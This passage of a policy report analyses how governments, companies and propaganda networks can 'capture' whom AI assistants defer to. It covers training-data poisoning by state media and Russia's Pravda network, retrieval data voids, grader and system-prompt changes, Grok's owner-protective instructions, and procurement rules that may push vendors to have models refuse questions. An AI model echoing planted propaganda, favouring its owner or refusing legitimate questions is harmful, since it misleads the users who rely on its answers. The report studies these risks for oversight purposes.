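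Outsiders would have to keep these records themselves because the site saves no conversations, according to its privacy page as reported by Bureaucracy Times. This protects people who ask about their health but leaves no archive that an inspector could later search for wrongly refused questions. GSA could make up for much of the missing record without storing anything about users by publishing the chatbot's instructions, permitted websites and refused topics, with the date of each change and the name of the official who approved it.

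## How a model's deference can be captured

Anyone who wants the public to trust an agency, company or movement can try to change how much weight AI assistants give its claims. They can do this through the text a model learns from, the pages it retrieves, its training or its instructions. Economists and political scientists have long studied a similar problem, called capture, in which an industry gains control of the regulator that is supposed to police it.

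The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry usually obtains its own regulation and that the rules mainly serve its interests. He thought researchers could infer a rule's real purpose from who gained by it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) object that almost every rule benefits somebody, so a search for winners nearly always succeeds. They also criticise the use of a famous 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney told a railroad president that the new federal railroad commission could be made "of great use to the railroads". The letter records one man's prediction and does not establish how the commission behaved.

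Carpenter and Moss therefore ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things, which carry over to an AI assistant as follows:

- *A standard.* The accuser has to state how much the assistant should defer to the source, in terms that others could dispute. One candidate is the rule of following official text unless it contradicts a large body of public evidence.
- *A shift.* The assistant's answers must have moved away from that standard and towards the interests of some party.
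- *Intent and action.* That party must have acted on purpose to bring about the shift, and its action must plausibly explain a good part of it.

They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefits of regulation. An assistant that trusts one agency too much on one subject would usually be a case of weak capture, which is a reason to repair the assistant instead of abandoning it.

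### Error, disagreement and lawful direction

If an assistant starts telling parents that vaccines may cause autism, the change could have several causes, only some of which involve capture.

The assistant's deference to the CDC's rewritten page could be an error. The search tool may have picked up the page's first paragraph, and the developer may have had no check for such changes. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. interfered with the page, but nobody changed the assistant's rule for weighing it. The deference could also be an honest disagreement, if the developer's medical staff decided that the agency still deserved the benefit of the doubt and would change their minds given better evidence.

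A law could require the sentence. If Congress, after open debate, required assistants to display the CDC's current wording, the law might be unwise, but voters could see it and elect people to repeal it. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests that one way to define the public interest is by statutes that have survived court challenges. Capture then means policy that departs from the statute to please an industry. This definition works less well if an industry drafted the statute, or in a country without free elections. In China, for example, the government regulates the developer DeepSeek, whose R1 model gave answers close to the government's political preferences.

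If officials privately persuaded the developer to trust the CDC more, and the developer hid this from its users, that would be much closer to capture. The answer alone is not enough to tell which case applies, so the evidence has to come from how the assistant was built and who influenced it.

### State media in training text

Government outlets often have no paywall and repeat the same phrases many times, which makes those phrases easy for a model to learn. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this effect in six linked studies, five of them about China.

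About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in a large open collection of training text, or 1.64%, shared long passages with a set of about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

To test whether such text changes answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an open-weight model, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The other two sets had weaker effects. The original model's output described China as an autocracy, but after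 the most training on scripted news, the output described it as a democracy.

Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they asked the models the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine raters, who did not know which answer was which, judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions that were not about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. Across 37 countries with a language largely their own, models also tended to favour the government more in the local language where the press was less free.

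Together, the six studies make a strong case that state media affect models, although each result has other possible explanations. For example, Chinese speakers might write more warmly about their country without any prompting from the state. The studies do not establish capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because Waight and colleagues believe that the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional, since Chinese officials were writing for human readers.

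A smaller analysis in the same work covers vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries and suggests that health agencies can influence models in a similar way. The effect seems to depend on a language being spoken mostly in one country. The health ministry there might largely determine what models have learned about vaccines in that language. The CDC has less of this influence because many other organisations write about vaccines in English.

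The supply of English text is changing too. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined pages from state-owned or state-funded media in web collections that developers use for training. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of these pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Most of the recent increase happened because independent public broadcasters and similar outlets blocked the software that collects pages.

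The 93% depends partly on how outlets are classified. Li and colleagues applied 2025 classifications to every year, and these count Voice of America and its sister outlets as controlled. With the 2022 classifications, the rise is from 33% to 82%. State media make up well under 1% of all English pages, but 17.8% of those in Uyghur. A similar shift could affect science if medical journals block collection while government health pages stay open.

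Researchers can detect this kind of influence by searching open training collections for copied passages. They can test closed models by supplying the first half of a distinctive sentence and checking whether the model completes it. Commercial models completed 3% to 10% of the Chinese state's characteristic phrases. Filtering out official websites would leave most of this material in place, because only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites.

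### Publishing in bulk for chatbots

Russia's Pravda network seems to be a deliberate attempt to influence models. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to fill training data than to reach human readers, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes how one developer filtered them out. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that leading chatbots reproduced the network's narratives in 33% of their answers, as reported by Meduza (2025).

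Later audits disagree about how well this works. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, repeatedly put 13 questions to four chatbots and found that 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, describe an audit of nearly 90,000 answers from five models to 6,000 questions. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions were about those narratives. But *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by GDI, a group that monitors disinformation, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers.

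The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. GDI asked only about "data voids", subjects that mainstream outlets do not cover. One question was whether Russia had taken a Ukrainian village that, by GDI's account, it had not. GDI also counted answers that repeated a claim with a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 48%. That comes to about 20% and 34% of all their answers, still far above 5%.

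Alyukov and colleagues also found that chatbots linked to Pravda sites almost only when asked about obscure claims. They conclude that chatbots use such sites because nothing better is available, and that there is little evidence of successful manipulation. However, someone can deliberately create or fill a gap in the available sources. An agency does both when it takes down an assessment and leaves a rival report online, at least for an assistant that searches only government sites.

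The Chinese and Russian cases therefore fail Carpenter and Moss's test for opposite reasons. The evidence of an effect is strong for Chinese state media, but there is little evidence of intent to influence models. The Pravda network probably has the intent, but its effect outside obscure subjects looks small.

### Ranked and excluded websites

Changing the documents a model retrieves can affect its answers much sooner than changing its training text. Li and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-4o, 720 questions about disputed territories such as Crimea and varied the documents the models could retrieve. When those documents included a country's state media, the answers moved towards that country's claims.

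Retrieving state media reduced the accuracy of English answers in 8 of 16 comparisons and improved it in 2, while retrieving Wikipedia improved it in 7 of 8. The comparison favors Wikipedia because the researchers defined accuracy as agreement with Wikipedia. Giving the models media from all the countries in a dispute made their answers more consistent across languages but tended to reduce accuracy the most. Adding more official sources therefore does not reliably correct bias in one of them.

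Excluding bad sources has limits as well. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to avoid. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false or contested claims hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34), perhaps because other websites had copied the claims. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect.

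Someone also has to decide which sites go on the list. The developer of TildeOpen removed websites under European Union sanctions from its training data, including the Pravda network. Excluding a covert propaganda operation is easy to defend, but it makes a political decision part of the model. A government hostile to climate science could use the same method to keep an assistant from finding the Climate.us copy of the National Climate Assessment.

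An auditor can look for such changes by saving the pages behind each answer. Links alone are not enough, because GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without citing sources. GDI's researchers had to work out the sources from the text of the answers.

### Guidelines and graders

A developer's post-training guidelines might tell graders to mark down any answer that contradicts the CDC. After Kennedy had a CDC web page about autism changed on 19 November 2025, graders following that rule would have penalised correct answers on the subject. That edit would have changed the model's behaviour without any change to the guidelines.

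A few slanted examples may be enough to influence a model. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which small numbers of ideologically biased example answers shifted models' positions, including on topics the examples did not cover.

Most evidence about real guidelines comes from leaks. Politico reported in August 2025 that a few months earlier, after President Trump returned to office, a contractor had revised its instructions for people grading an Apple model's answers. The new version listed diversity policies as a controversial subject. Apple denied that it had changed its policy. The timing suggests political pressure, but a company may also revise guidelines because public debate has changed, and Politico did not establish that any official had asked for the revision.

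If a developer releases an open-weight model's versions from before and after post-training, outsiders can compare them. With a closed model, they can only ask the same questions at each release, which may reveal that the answers changed but not who wanted the change.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

A developer can change a system prompt in minutes and affect every later conversation. The best-documented cases involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

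In February 2025, users discovered an instruction for Grok, xAI's chatbot, to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. This rule about deference protected xAI's owner and the president he was then working for. xAI removed it, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said an employee had added it without approval.

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised prompt change that instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and to review prompt changes before they took effect. It also said it would monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

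The public file soon proved useful. In July 2025 it showed that xAI had told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler.

xAI removed the line about political incorrectness, but it later attributed the posts to old instructions that a software update had accidentally brought back for 16 hours. Some of these told Grok to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. A reader of the public file could not have known that they were active.

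The same month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering questions about subjects such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The programmer Simon Willison found no instruction to do this in the prompt, so reading the prompt would not have revealed the behaviour. xAI said the model had reasoned that it should align itself with the company. To correct this, xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis.

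The *New York Times* asked different versions of Grok 41 political questions. It found that by 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of them and to the left on about a third, mostly questions about social issues.

Grok's February instruction comes closest to capture, because it protected people whom an assistant ought to judge impartially. Nobody has shown that Musk asked for it, so the evidence of intent is incomplete. But an owner may not need to ask if employees can guess what he wants, so intent is an especially hard test to meet inside a company.

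### Officials and developers in private

Private contact can affect any of these settings without leaving a visible sign in the model. *AI, Tech Leaders Are Lobbying Trump Health Officials* (2026), a KFF Health News investigation reprinted in The Gilmer Mirror, describes a government-run chat room on the workplace messaging service Slack. Federal health officials had used it since August 2025 to talk with technology executives and investors. The reporters reviewed thousands of messages, as well as meeting transcripts and video recordings.

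Officials used the chat room to invite companies to a session on health chatbots that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held in February 2026. At least 35 industry organisations attended, and the invitees included Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Apple and Google. The FDA, which regulates health apps as medical devices, did not list the meeting on its public calendar. A government adviser told the companies the session was a chance to "help FDA shape future guidance".

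Legal experts told the reporters that the chat room resembles a federal advisory panel, which would have to work in public. The Energy Department's Climate Working Group violated the same requirement. Amy Gleason, the official who opened the chat room, called the wider programme "an open, voluntary technical collaboration".

This is evidence of companies influencing their regulator, the kind of capture Stigler described, but not of officials changing what any chatbot tells its users. Still, the companies want light regulation and government payment for AI health services, and officials can help with both. If an official suggested that a chatbot should rely more on the CDC, a company would have reasons to agree that were unrelated to the quality of the CDC's evidence.

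Closed channels occur under both parties. The Washington Examiner's *HHS secretly coordinated with Democratic donor-linked groups to shape IRA implementation* reports that health officials under President Biden used a private chat with left-leaning groups while carrying out the drug-price provisions of the Inflation Reduction Act.

Officials also use the word "capture" against their opponents. According to Gizmodo, two senior Trump health officials accused the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include large technology companies, of taking "regulatory capture to a whole new level". Carpenter and Moss would ask for the same evidence of capture whichever side made the accusation.

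### Developers, industries and campaign groups

Carpenter and Moss note that labour unions and activists, like industries, can capture a rule. Most of the methods available to a government are also available to these groups. An oil industry association could publish thousands of free, similarly worded pages on climate uncertainty. A drug company could pay for the experts who write example answers about its products. A campaign group could press a developer to include it among the expert bodies the assistant consults.

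A group can also disguise who it is. The Foundation to Battle Injustice is named like a human rights organisation, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company, founded it, and it is under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises a study by the British think tank Demos, which examined 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six answers supported or amplified the foundation's claims, and another 31% used its narratives without mentioning their origin. In one case, a Mistral model cited the foundation to confirm a false story about senior Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power stations.

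A developer can most easily influence whom an assistant defers to, because it controls the training, the search tool and the prompt. It can also favour itself on subjects in which it has a stake, such as whether AI chatbots give safe medical advice. A government agency would then be the more independent source, and an assistant that deferred less to it would serve the developer's interests.

### What each remedy can reveal

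The main proposals for exposing capture work well on some routes and barely at all on others.

| Route | Published system prompt | Repeated test questions | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of text | Nothing | A gradual change between models, without its cause | The training text |
| Retrieval | Only source rules written in the prompt | A sudden change, if testers save the pages used | Dated lists of permitted and excluded sites |
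| Post-training | Nothing | A change at a new release, without its cause | Guidelines and a sample of graded answers |
| System prompt | The change itself, if the file is complete | A sudden change | A full record of the instructions in use |
| Private contact | Nothing | Its effects, if there are any | Correspondence |

Developers can publish their prompts with little effort, and anyone can read them, but Grok's July failure shows that a published prompt may not match the one in use. An outside auditor with access to the developer's systems could check whether the two match.

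Asking the same questions repeatedly covers more routes of capture, provided that testers ask often enough to tell a real change from ordinary variation. Alyukov and colleagues found that, 17% of the time, Gemini's answers to the same question differed on whether they supported a false claim. Mistral gave four different kinds of answer when GDI asked it eight times about the Ukrainian village.

Suppose a chatbot normally repeats a false claim 10% of the time, and someone's interference raises this to 30%. A tester who asks 20 times and raises an alarm at five or more false answers will catch the change about 76% of the time. When nothing has changed, the same test will give a false alarm about 4% of the time. If the tester instead asks 100 times and raises an alarm at 18 or more false answers, they will catch the change more than 99% of the time, and the false alarm rate will fall to about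 1%.

Greene and Shapiro have automated this kind of audit, so it can run almost continuously. One score is not enough, because each model in their results led on a different measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin websites, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin positions. In a related audit of election information, every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish than in English, so an English-only audit could miss a problem that affects millions of Americans.

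Auditors also have to decide whether to publish their questions. Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not releasing its full set, because nobody could check whether the questions were fair. But a developer that knows the questions can correct only the answers to those questions. Publishing old questions while keeping a similar set private would mostly solve both problems.

None of these tests can show who asked for a change, so proof of intent usually has to come from correspondence. Freedom of information requests can uncover the government's side of that correspondence, as they did with the teachers' union's emails to the CDC, but often only after many users have received the answers. Developers could shorten the delay by publishing every government request to change how a model answers or which sources it relies on, with the date and the agency's name. Many technology companies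 already publish figures on government requests for user data. Officials who expected their requests to become public would also have more reason to make them openly and explain them.

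## Government rules on truthful and neutral AI

A government can also openly set how much a model defers to it, by writing requirements into laws or contracts. An executive order of July 2025 allows US agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral, and several agencies have since made those two requirements contract terms. None of these documents specifies who decides what is scientifically true, so a vendor whose assistant contradicts an agency's web page can't be sure whether it has broken its contract.

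### The order and the reasons for it

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles" for large language models (LLMs):

- *Truth-seeking.* A model must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". It must give priority to historical accuracy, "scientific inquiry" and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".
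- *Ideological neutrality.* A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find them.

The order gives three examples of what it is meant to prevent. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. Another refused to make images of the achievements of white people but accepted the same request for other groups. A third answered that nobody should "misgender" a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order says that although the government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market, it must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda.

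That is a reasonable position for a buyer, and few scientists would object to the first principle as written. But the order provides no reference for checking disputed scientific claims, whereas an agency that buys thermometers can check them against a reference instrument.

The order takes a position on some disputed subjects. Its description of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which social scientists study with data and debate. A model that summarised this research fairly would satisfy the first principle but might breach the second.

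### The budget office memo

Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply the order in memorandum M-26-04 of 11 December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

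1. an acceptable use policy;
2. a model, system or data card, which summarises the training process, the known risks and the results of tests;
3. resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
4. a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

If its planned use calls for more information, an agency may also ask for system prompts, especially those governing how a model responds when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A developer's instruction to trust or distrust the CDC would appear in these prompts. The agency may also ask about the types of output that filters block, the results of bias tests, and any feature that makes a model cite its sources.

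Agencies can also ask a vendor about changes it made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one. A vendor might therefore have to disclose that it adjusted a model for China, the European Union or California, but the memo has no similar item for adjustments that a federal official requested. An American user asking about a federal assessment would most need to know about those federal requests.

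A vendor that does not comply first gets a chance to fix the problem. If it fails to, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor then pays the cost of removing the model. Vought tells agencies to label the transparency requirements "material to eligibility and payment", which makes it easier to terminate a contract for default. The label may also expose vendors to the False Claims Act, under which a contractor that knowingly misrepresents its compliance with a material requirement can owe three times the government's losses. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

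*White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) welcomes the memo's aims but objects that the memo does not explain how to determine whether an answer is accurate. Hickok's claim that language models have no mechanism for determining facts is too strong, since an assistant with retrieval can compare a statement with published studies. Her criticism of enforcement is more convincing, because vendors run and report their own evaluations, users' complaints mostly go to the vendor, and agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable".

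Hickok's main example is Grok. Civil society groups, including her own, warned the budget office that Grok's record of conspiratorial answers violated the order, but the administration kept expanding its use of the model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok noted that nobody had imposed any by March 2026.

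Financial penalties are also weak when models cost agencies almost nothing. In September 2025, xAI agreed to supply Grok for 18 months at $0.42 per agency, and OpenAI charged $1. Losing that payment would hurt either company much less than a public finding that its model is biased or exclusion from later, larger contracts.

### The Energy Department's clause

On 8 May 2026 the Department of Energy, which had published the rival climate report the year before, sent its contracting officers a letter with a ready-made clause. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) defines truth-seeking as aiming for "factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations". It defines neutrality as not systematically favouring or disfavouring "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default.

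The word "viewpoint" does not appear in the order's two principles, and it covers much more than "partisan". If a contractor's assistant consistently told users that the department's climate report leaves out most of the relevant evidence, the assistant would be disfavouring a viewpoint held by the department, its customer.

Contractors must test for this kind of bias, using "prompt-pair" tests where feasible. A tester writes two requests that differ only in political direction, such as requests for the best case for and the best case against a carbon tax, and compares the length and tone of the replies and how readily the model complies. This works well for policy, but equal treatment is the wrong standard when one request is for evidence that vaccines are safe and the other is for evidence that they cause autism. An accurate model will answer those two very differently, and requiring it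 to treat them equally would reward false balance.

The government can act if it "reasonably determines" that a contractor has materially failed to comply. It first notifies the contractor and sets a period for corrections, which the contractor pays for. After that it may withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or terminate the contract. The contractor can argue that the determination was unreasonable and take the dispute to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. A judge there could hear expert evidence on the science, but probably long after the assistant had changed its answers.

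The clause does not yet cover management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories. Much of the government's own climate modelling takes place in those laboratories. The department said it had not yet included these contracts because the policy is difficult to apply to research.

### How the purchasing clause changed

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs America.gov, also negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, so its wording matters more than any single department's. It published two drafts before the final text. The GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released in March, copied both principles from the order. It also required contractors to check a system's output against "verified factual sources", but didn't state who would verify them, so an agency might have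 nominated its own website.

The June draft was stricter about bias. As Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, the draft dropped the qualifier "commercial efforts", so contractors had to ensure compliance. It also listed ways ideology might enter a model, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning, system prompts and the documents a model retrieves. The last of these would have included ranking Danish vaccine studies above the CDC's page in a developer's search tool.

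GSA received more than 75 comments. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, while a contractors' association wrote that its members often run other companies' models and "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". BSA, a software trade group, called the principles infeasible to implement and wanted the clause to exclude retrieval and knowledge bases. In August, the civil liberties group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations also asked GSA to remove the principles, which they considered ill-defined.

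GSA released the final clause on 28 September 2026, the day before America.gov opened, and it took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes the main changes:

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure both principles | Ensure both principles | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
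| Partisan or ideological judgments | Banned, with DEI as the example of a dogma | Banned, with no example | No express ban |
| Suspension of a model | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's share of removal costs | Reasonable costs | Up to a percentage set by the contracting officer | Up to 25% of the order |

GSA kept the right to run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content". It still expects contractors to document, on request, how they test for compliance with the "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer lists them. According to the law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours, and the clause overrides any conflicting company policy. That would include a developer's published rules for its model.

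Reactions were mostly favourable. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to the principles with "Hallelujah". *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) also quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who feared that officials could declare any content "ideological" and refuse to work with its maker. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter text left fewer openings for political use, but that an official could still try "to force the hand of a vendor".

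The final wording requires contractors to use reasonable efforts to make a model prioritise accuracy, but says they "must acknowledge uncertainty" where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Read literally, only the duty to express doubt is absolute. GSA may not have intended this, but a vendor's lawyer would notice that too many caveats are safer than too few. The people who rewrote the federal climate plan in 2003 and the CDC's autism page in 2025 did so by adding doubt.

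### The Pentagon's guidance

The Pentagon followed on 20 October 2026 with a memorandum from John Tenaglia, who directs its contracting policy. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that Tenaglia told the armed services they must comply with the White House directives and supplied three templates. Buyers use one to choose the documents they need, another to tell vendors what to submit, and the third to write the requirements into the contract.

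The guidance lets each part of the department adapt the language to the risk of its purchase. That makes sense, because a tool that sorts spare parts does not need the same scrutiny as one that advises military families on vaccines. But the Army and the Navy could then buy the same model on different terms and reach different conclusions about the same answer.

### An answer that contradicts the agency's page

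Suppose an agency buys an assistant for the public, and a parent asks it whether vaccines cause autism. It could answer that they do not, and add that the CDC's page now suggests otherwise without citing a new study. Or it could repeat the page's statement that studies have not ruled out a link. Someone could object to either answer under each of these texts.

| Text | Who decides whether the vendor complied | Objection to contradicting the page | Objection to repeating the page |
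|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The agency that bought the model | It fails to acknowledge uncertainty | It is not truthful |
| Budget office memo | The same agency, largely from the vendor's documents | The same, perhaps after a user's complaint | The same |
| Energy Department clause | The government, if its judgment is reasonable | It disfavours a viewpoint | It is not factual and grounded |
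| GSA clause | The government, which can use its own tests | It omits uncertainty or adds "ideological" content | The vendor made too little effort to be accurate |
| Pentagon guidance | The part of the department that is buying | Depends on the contract's wording | Depends on the contract's wording |

The order is better read as favouring the answer that contradicts the page. It makes no exception to "truthful" for official statements, and it requires a model to acknowledge uncertainty only where *reliable* information conflicts. A page that a politician rewrote without new evidence does not make the research unreliable. None of the order, the memo or the clauses instructs a model to follow an agency's website, and a vendor could fairly argue that such an instruction would itself be a hidden partisan judgment.

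But the people who apply the text work for the agency. At the Department of Health and Human Services, the contracting officers answer to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who ordered the change to the page. They could say that the assistant failed to acknowledge uncertainty, and quote the page's argument about unexcluded risks almost word for word as evidence. The most useful part of the answer explains who changed the page and why, but they might object to it as "unsolicited ideological content" because the parent had not asked about Kennedy. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* similarly complained that the March draft offered no standard for distinguishing ideological content from a legitimate safety measure.

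The present administration is unlikely to penalize a vendor whose model repeats the 2025 version of the page, but contracts and templates can stay in use after the officials who wrote them leave. A later health secretary could restore the old page and cite the same sentence about truthfulness against a vendor whose model still repeated the 2025 version.

Disclosure gives vendors only partial protection. The order lets them meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by publishing a system prompt or specification, so a company could state openly that its model weighs the CDC against other medical bodies. That would help it answer a charge of hidden bias but not a charge of untruth. A vendor that wants to avoid both charges can have its model decline the question. GSA's March draft would have barred models from refusing on the basis of company policy, but the June draft dropped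 that provision along with the rest of a very broad licence for the government. Vendors may now find it easiest to have the model refuse, which may also be the least useful response for the parent.

### Removing misinformation and climate change from the risk framework

The White House also released an AI Action Plan on the day of the executive order. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, publishes the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide that many companies use to manage the risks of AI. According to a notice on the framework, the plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change, and a revised version is in progress.

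The plan's stated purpose was to protect free speech and keep what it called social engineering out of AI. The case is strongest for "misinformation", a label that officials and companies have sometimes applied too early. Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made until May 2021, when it reversed the policy because the virus's origin was still unresolved. A framework for suppressing misinformation that doesn't specify who identifies it has the same gap as an order for truthful AI that doesn't specify who decides what is true.

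Even with the word deleted, a developer still has to decide what its model should do with a false claim from a trusted source, but would have less federal guidance on how to do it. Climate change differs from the other entries on the list because it is a physical process and the subject of a federal assessment that Congress requires. A developer could reasonably take its removal as a sign that the government would prefer not to hear about climate change.

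The framework is voluntary, but contracts can make it binding. The Energy Department's letter requires AI systems to comply with NIST's guidance on the framework, and GSA's March draft called for documentation consistent with it. NIST could therefore change what vendors have to test for by revising a handbook, without anyone amending a contract.

### State officials' letters to AI companies

States have pressured developers more directly. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after a conservative group reported that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He demanded internal records about how the companies designed their models. He also suggested that the companies might be violating the state's consumer protection law and could lose their federal immunity for content that other people post.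 Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to rank anyone.

Users have an interest in knowing whether a company has biased its product against a politician, and an attorney general may investigate deceptive business practices. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, so no official record could prove it wrong. The immunity Bailey mentioned, under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, also does not depend on political neutrality.

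Five secretaries of state had a much better case in August 2024, when they wrote to Elon Musk about Grok. Grok had wrongly told users that the deadline for adding new candidates to the ballot had passed in several states. Election law sets these deadlines, and these officials administer it, so they were the right people to correct the answer. Musk's company changed Grok to direct users with election questions to Vote.gov.

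### Limits under the First Amendment

The US Supreme Court addressed how far officials may push private companies in two decisions in 2024. In *NRA v. Vullo*, New York's former top financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association after a school shooting. The association alleged that she also told executives at Lloyd's she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise and try to persuade, but they may not use their power over a company to punish or suppress someone else's speech.

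Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's tone and authority over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned bad consequences. Under this test, a CDC scientist can safely send developers an updated measles schedule and ask them to use it. An official who regulates health chatbots would have a much weaker case if he hinted at slower approvals for models that contradict the autism page. Bailey's letters also had warning signs of coercion, because they combined legal authority, a demand for documents and a reference to losing legal immunity.

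*Murthy v. Missouri* shows why such a rule may be hard to enforce. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued over the Biden administration's efforts to get platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. White House staff had sent angry messages, and the president had said that platforms were killing people. The Court held, six to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown that particular officials caused particular restrictions or were likely to do so again. The platforms had begun moderating such posts before the pressure and had their own reasons for doing so. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, considered the pressure more subtle than Vullo's but no less coercive.

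Someone who suspects that officials have influenced a chatbot would face an even higher barrier. A social media user knows when a platform has deleted a post, but a parent who receives a slightly more doubtful answer about vaccines has no record of what the chatbot would otherwise have said. The parent would need to trace the difference through training, retrieval and instructions to a conversation with officials in Washington. The developer could sue more easily, but might not want to if it had government contracts or needed a regulator's approval. Even after the National Rifle Association's victory, an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages.

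The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Court upheld an instruction to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding arts grants, and reasoned that vagueness matters less when the government is a patron than when it threatens punishment. Vendors would therefore struggle to defeat the "Unbiased AI Principles" on vagueness alone.

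The Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government could not make groups fighting AIDS adopt its position on prostitution as a condition of funding, because the condition governed what they said outside the funded programme. The executive order could raise a similar problem, since it covers how vendors develop their models and most companies sell the same underlying model to everyone. A separate system prompt for federal users would probably be lawful. Terms that in practice forced a company to retrain its public model would be more doubtful. Judges have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they do.

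### China's rules and audits of Chinese models

China regulates what chatbots tell the public, regardless of who buys them. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and require services to uphold "core socialist values". The measures forbid content that incites subversion of state power, damages the country's image or spreads false and harmful information. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

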